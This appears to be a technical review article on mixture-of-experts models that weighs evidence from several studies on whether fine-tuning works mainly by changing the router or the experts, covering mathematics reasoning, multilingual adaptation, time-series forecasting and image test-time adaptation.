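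The comparison mentioned earlier sampled 32 alternatives to the router's choice for each token in Qwen3's final layer. On the 6.9% of tokens where the model was least confident, the router's choice gave the next token in a correct solution a probability of 40.2%, and the best choice gave it 60.6%. Some gap is inevitable because the best choice is picked from 33 options, the router's own and the 32 alternatives. The router's choice ranked roughly where a middling choice would rank among random variations on it. It came first on only 0.8% of these tokens, compared with 3% expected by chance, but was in the top ten on 36.7%, compared with 30% expected by chance.

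The training procedure supplies the missing comparison:

1. Find tokens in correct solutions to which the model gives a probability below about 90%.
2. Sample alternative sets of experts (32 for Qwen3, 16 for gpt-oss), run each set and measure the loss.
3. If the best set beats the router's choice, raise the scores of the experts found only in the better set and lower those found only in the worse one. The larger the improvement, the stronger the push.

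The researchers trained each model on about 2,200 solutions, then tested both on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and 30 from HMMT 2025. They generated 160 answers to each problem and calculated pass@K, the probability that at least one of K answers is correct. For example, if 16 of the 160 answers are correct, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%.

The new routers gave a higher pass@K at most values of K, on both sets of problems and in both models. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap over part of that range. The researchers call the shifts small and treat them as "a minimal existence check". The intervals account for randomness in sampling answers, but not for the choice of problems or randomness in training.

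A breakdown by token also points to a small effect. When the researchers ran the new router on solutions written by the original model, the token that model had chosen ranked first in 1.9% of the least confident predictions, up from 0.6%. The published figures imply that the average probability of the next token, across all tokens, rose only from about 89.6% to 89.8%. When the model wrote solutions with the new router, the share of least confident predictions fell from 9.8% to 8.2%.

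This is good evidence that re-weighting can matter. The experts and everything that produces the hidden states reaching the final layer were frozen, so any change in the prediction for the same preceding text must come from the new weights.

This result is not evidence that models ordinarily adapt by changing the gate. The procedure used comparisons that ordinary training lacks, and it froze the experts, so the model could improve only by changing the gate. An equally small update to the experts might have done as well or better. The conditions also changed little, since the training and test problems were all mathematical. Prashant and colleagues showed that re-weighting is enough for adaptation when only the frequencies of hidden categories change, but nothing suggests that competition mathematics meets their assumptions.

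### Keeping the router and training the experts

Models can also adapt well without a new router. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Routed Fine-Tuning*, attached a small trainable module Δᵢ to each frozen expert and reused the existing gate weights:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(h) · [Eᵢ(h) + Δᵢ(h)]

With OLMoE, this method averaged 59.4% over 14 reasoning benchmarks, compared with 50.5% for a standard method that adapts the attention layers and has the same number of trainable parameters active per token. The comparison somewhat favours the modules, because the model has 64 per layer and runs only eight on each token. On commonsense questions, training a new router for 64 modules gave worse results than reusing the old one, although new routers for fewer modules often did better.

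*ExPLoRe* (2026), a study of image models, recommends freezing the routing parameters during fine-tuning to preserve the assignment of image patches to experts. Freezing them can only partly preserve this assignment, because the experts in earlier layers still change, which alters the hidden states that later routers receive.

### Measuring how far each part moved

He, Ding and colleagues trained routers and experts together and measured how far the router's probabilities and the layer's output moved from those of the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning shifted the routing considerably. Their method, ExpertCondenser, barely moved the router's probabilities but changed the outputs more. It also gave better results. For example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 73.1% on arithmetic problems with ExpertCondenser and 65.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that the method adapts the model by changing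 its experts instead of rerouting tokens.

However, the router's probabilities may understate the change in routing. ExpertCondenser runs two experts per layer on every token, which is half of the four that Qwen1.5-MoE selects. Like DeepSeek-V3, it uses biased scores only to select experts. If the researchers calculated their divergence from the unbiased scores, it would miss changes in which experts run.

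*Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) concludes the opposite about an audio language model with 128 experts per layer. After reinforcement learning, the gate in layer 45 had drifted about three times as far as the experts (0.0018 against 0.0006), and the researchers infer that training mainly taught the model new routing. In layer 0 the experts had drifted further than the gate (0.0011 against 0.0003), so the inference fits only the later layers. These distances are also a poor guide to how much each change affects the model's output. A tiny change in the gate can send a token to a different expert if two scores are nearly tied, and changing an expert even slightly alters its output on every token it receives.

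Fine-tuning methods can have similar effects on expert utilisation rates but differ in more important ways. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*, fine-tuned Moonlight-16B-A3B on 20,000 mathematics examples by several methods. The change in each expert's utilisation rate was similar under all of them, but accuracy on mathematics was 45.8% when training gently pulled the router towards its original behaviour, 31.9% with a load-balancing loss and 29.4% with neither. The methods also differed in which experts processed each token and which experts tended to run together.

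One of the successful methods penalised changes only to the router's parameters and left the experts and attention layers free to change. This suggests that much of the useful adaptation took place outside the router. In a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the gentle pull again beat the load-balancing loss, but Lee and colleagues caution that its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning depends on the model.

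They also found that forcing the original routing pattern on the model during training sharply reduced performance, and they conclude that the constraint has to be soft. But the forced version used one set of experts for all tokens in a question and one set for all tokens in an answer, so it removed token-by-token routing as well as tightening the constraint.

### Teaching an English model other languages

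Training on new languages is a large change for a model. In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) took OLMoE, which had been trained mostly on English, and continued training it on 35 billion tokens. They drew documents equally from English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian, and measured expert use by averaging router probabilities.

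The original model spread English over many experts. It concentrated the other languages on fewer experts, particularly in the middle and later layers, and used much the same ones for each of these languages. Continued training spread the other languages over more experts. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between languages fell slightly in the earliest layer, stayed about the same in the middle layers and rose mainly in the last ones. Khandelwal and colleagues had expected languages to separate more generally, but they conclude that routing became diffuse and language-independent in the early and middle layers, with language specialisation mainly in the final layers.

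In the middle layers, further training changed how widely the model spread each language across experts. It hardly changed the differences in routing between languages, so those layers did not become much more language-independent than they already were. Models without such training also share experts across languages in the middle layers, but *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* found language specialisation in their early layers as well as the late ones.

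The load-balancing loss, which remained active, may explain much of the spreading. Suppose English uses all 64 experts evenly and the other languages use only eight. If 2% of tokens are not English, those eight experts carry 1.14 times the average load, and the loss penalizes the imbalance only slightly. If six sevenths are not English, they carry seven times the average, and the loss penalizes it heavily. Expert use would then spread out even if this did not otherwise help the model.

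The model learned the six new languages. Its score on a test of Finnish grammar rose from 75.3% to 96.3%, and it improved in the other five languages too. But the routing counts do not show how much of this came from the router, because training also changed other parts of the model.

In the final layer, routing followed shared vocabulary more closely than language family. Khandelwal and colleagues split parallel Bible chapters into tokens and measured how many tokens each pair of languages shared. The rank correlation between this overlap and routing divergence was −0.56, stronger than for geographic distance, grammar, sound systems or family. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and have similar routing. English and Dutch are both Germanic, but they share about 9% of their tokens and their routing differs.

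Hindi and Marathi share a script, which probably accounts for part of this. The final layer also prepares the prediction of the next token, so languages that use the same tokens may need similar processing there. An expert that looks specialised in a language may instead be specialised in a set of tokens. Comparing how the model routes shared tokens in each language would help to distinguish these two cases.

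Khandelwal and colleagues then used expert counts to decide what to train for six further languages, updating only selected experts and the routers in the last two layers.

| What they trained | Average score on grammar tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 76.9% |
| Randomly chosen experts | 73.8% |
| Experts most specific to a related language | 78.7% |
| The same, plus five experts per layer that all languages use heavily | 83.6% |
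| The whole model | 89.7% |

Expert use helped show where training would help most. But the experts that every language used contributed more than the language-specific ones, and the selected experts themselves had to change. The model therefore adapted through relearning guided by routing patterns, rather than by re-weighting unchanged experts.

### Routing trained to follow regimes

In most mixtures, an expert's role emerges during training and can drift afterwards. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *AME-TS*, tied experts to roles in advance. Their forecasting model describes each series by four scores between 0 and 1:

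- forecastability, or how far the series' variation is concentrated at a few frequencies;
- seasonality, or how much of the variation around the trend a repeating pattern explains;
- trend, or how far a fitted straight line rises or falls relative to the series' range;
- sparsity, or 1 minus the number of distinct values divided by the length of the series.

Each property has its own group of experts. A small separate network estimates the scores, which determine a target share for each expert. With one expert per property and scores of 0.6, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4, the targets are 30%, 40%, 10% and 20%, less a portion for shared experts that handle unclear cases. Training penalises the difference between the router's probabilities p and the targets q:

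penalty = λ · Σₑ pₑ · ln(pₑ / qₑ)

The strength λ increases with depth, so early layers are freer to learn general features. Once training ends, the model routes without the targets.

Wang, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the model on M5, a set of 30,490 daily sales series from Walmart that was absent from its earlier training. On 1,000 of the series, they measured how often the top-ranked expert was the same as before fine-tuning. In a standard mixture, agreement fell from about 0.73 to 0.40 over the period they plotted. In AME-TS, it fell only from about 0.90 to 0.84 when they removed the penalty during fine-tuning, and it stayed high when they kept the penalty.

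The gap is large, but part of it could come from differences in how the two models distribute tokens among experts. Two unrelated sets of routing choices that each send 90% of tokens to the same expert would still agree at least 81% of the time. A standard router with many near-ties between experts could also change its top expert often while its weights barely move.

Experts can also change while routing stays stable. Fine-tuning reduced AME-TS's forecasting error on M5 from 0.613 to 0.506, with help from an added day-of-week input, but the routing changed little. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from changes in the experts and other parts of the model.

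Wang, Xue and colleagues show that the router's scores cluster by regime much more clearly in AME-TS than in a standard mixture, but this is weak evidence that the model found the regimes itself. The researchers chose the regimes beforehand and trained the router to follow them, and the regime labels come from the same network that set the training targets. The clusters do show that the router learned to recognise the properties behind these regimes from its hidden states, which is useful.

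Forecast accuracy is better evidence that the properties are worth using. The guided model beat a standard mixture, and its forecasts got worse when any of the four properties was dropped, especially forecastability or sparsity. Some of the benefit may still come from dividing the series among experts consistently, whatever property is used. In the volatility study, sorting stocks by industry worked about as well as sorting them by volatility. A useful control for AME-TS would tie the experts to an arbitrary property, such as whether a series starts above its average.

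### Experts that diverge during use

Adaptation can be orderly even when the experts have no separate functions to begin with. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MoETTA*, adapted image classifiers to a mixed stream of unlabelled pictures, including blurred and noisy photographs and, in some tests, sketches. Their experts are versions of the layer normalisation step, which standardises a hidden state, multiplies it by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. Expert i adds its own offsets to the frozen originals:

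output = (γ + Δγᵢ) · ĥ + (β + Δβᵢ)

where ĥ is the standardised hidden state. All offsets start at zero, so the experts are initially identical and switching between them has no effect. For each image, the router in each layer picks one expert. Training on the incoming images then updates the router and the offsets to make the model's predictions more certain, with an added load-balancing loss.

As adaptation continued, the experts' parameters grew less alike, especially in the early layers. Averaging over the three mixtures of images Fan and colleagues tested gives a rough idea of what each part contributed.

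| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.2% |
| EATA, which adapts one set of normalisation parameters for all images | 63.1% |
| MoETTA, with the router not learning from the certainty of predictions | 64.0% |
| Full MoETTA | 66.2% |

Most of the improvement came from changing the normalisation parameters, which a method without experts can also do. Training the router on the certainty of predictions added about two points, so sending images to suitable experts also helped. The experts' parameters diverged, but this does not show that one expert handles blur and another sketches, because experts that received random shares of the images would probably diverge somewhat too.

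The differences between MoETTA's experts arose during adaptation, but a log of expert use would show a router dividing images among several experts, much as it would for a model that re-weights fixed experts.
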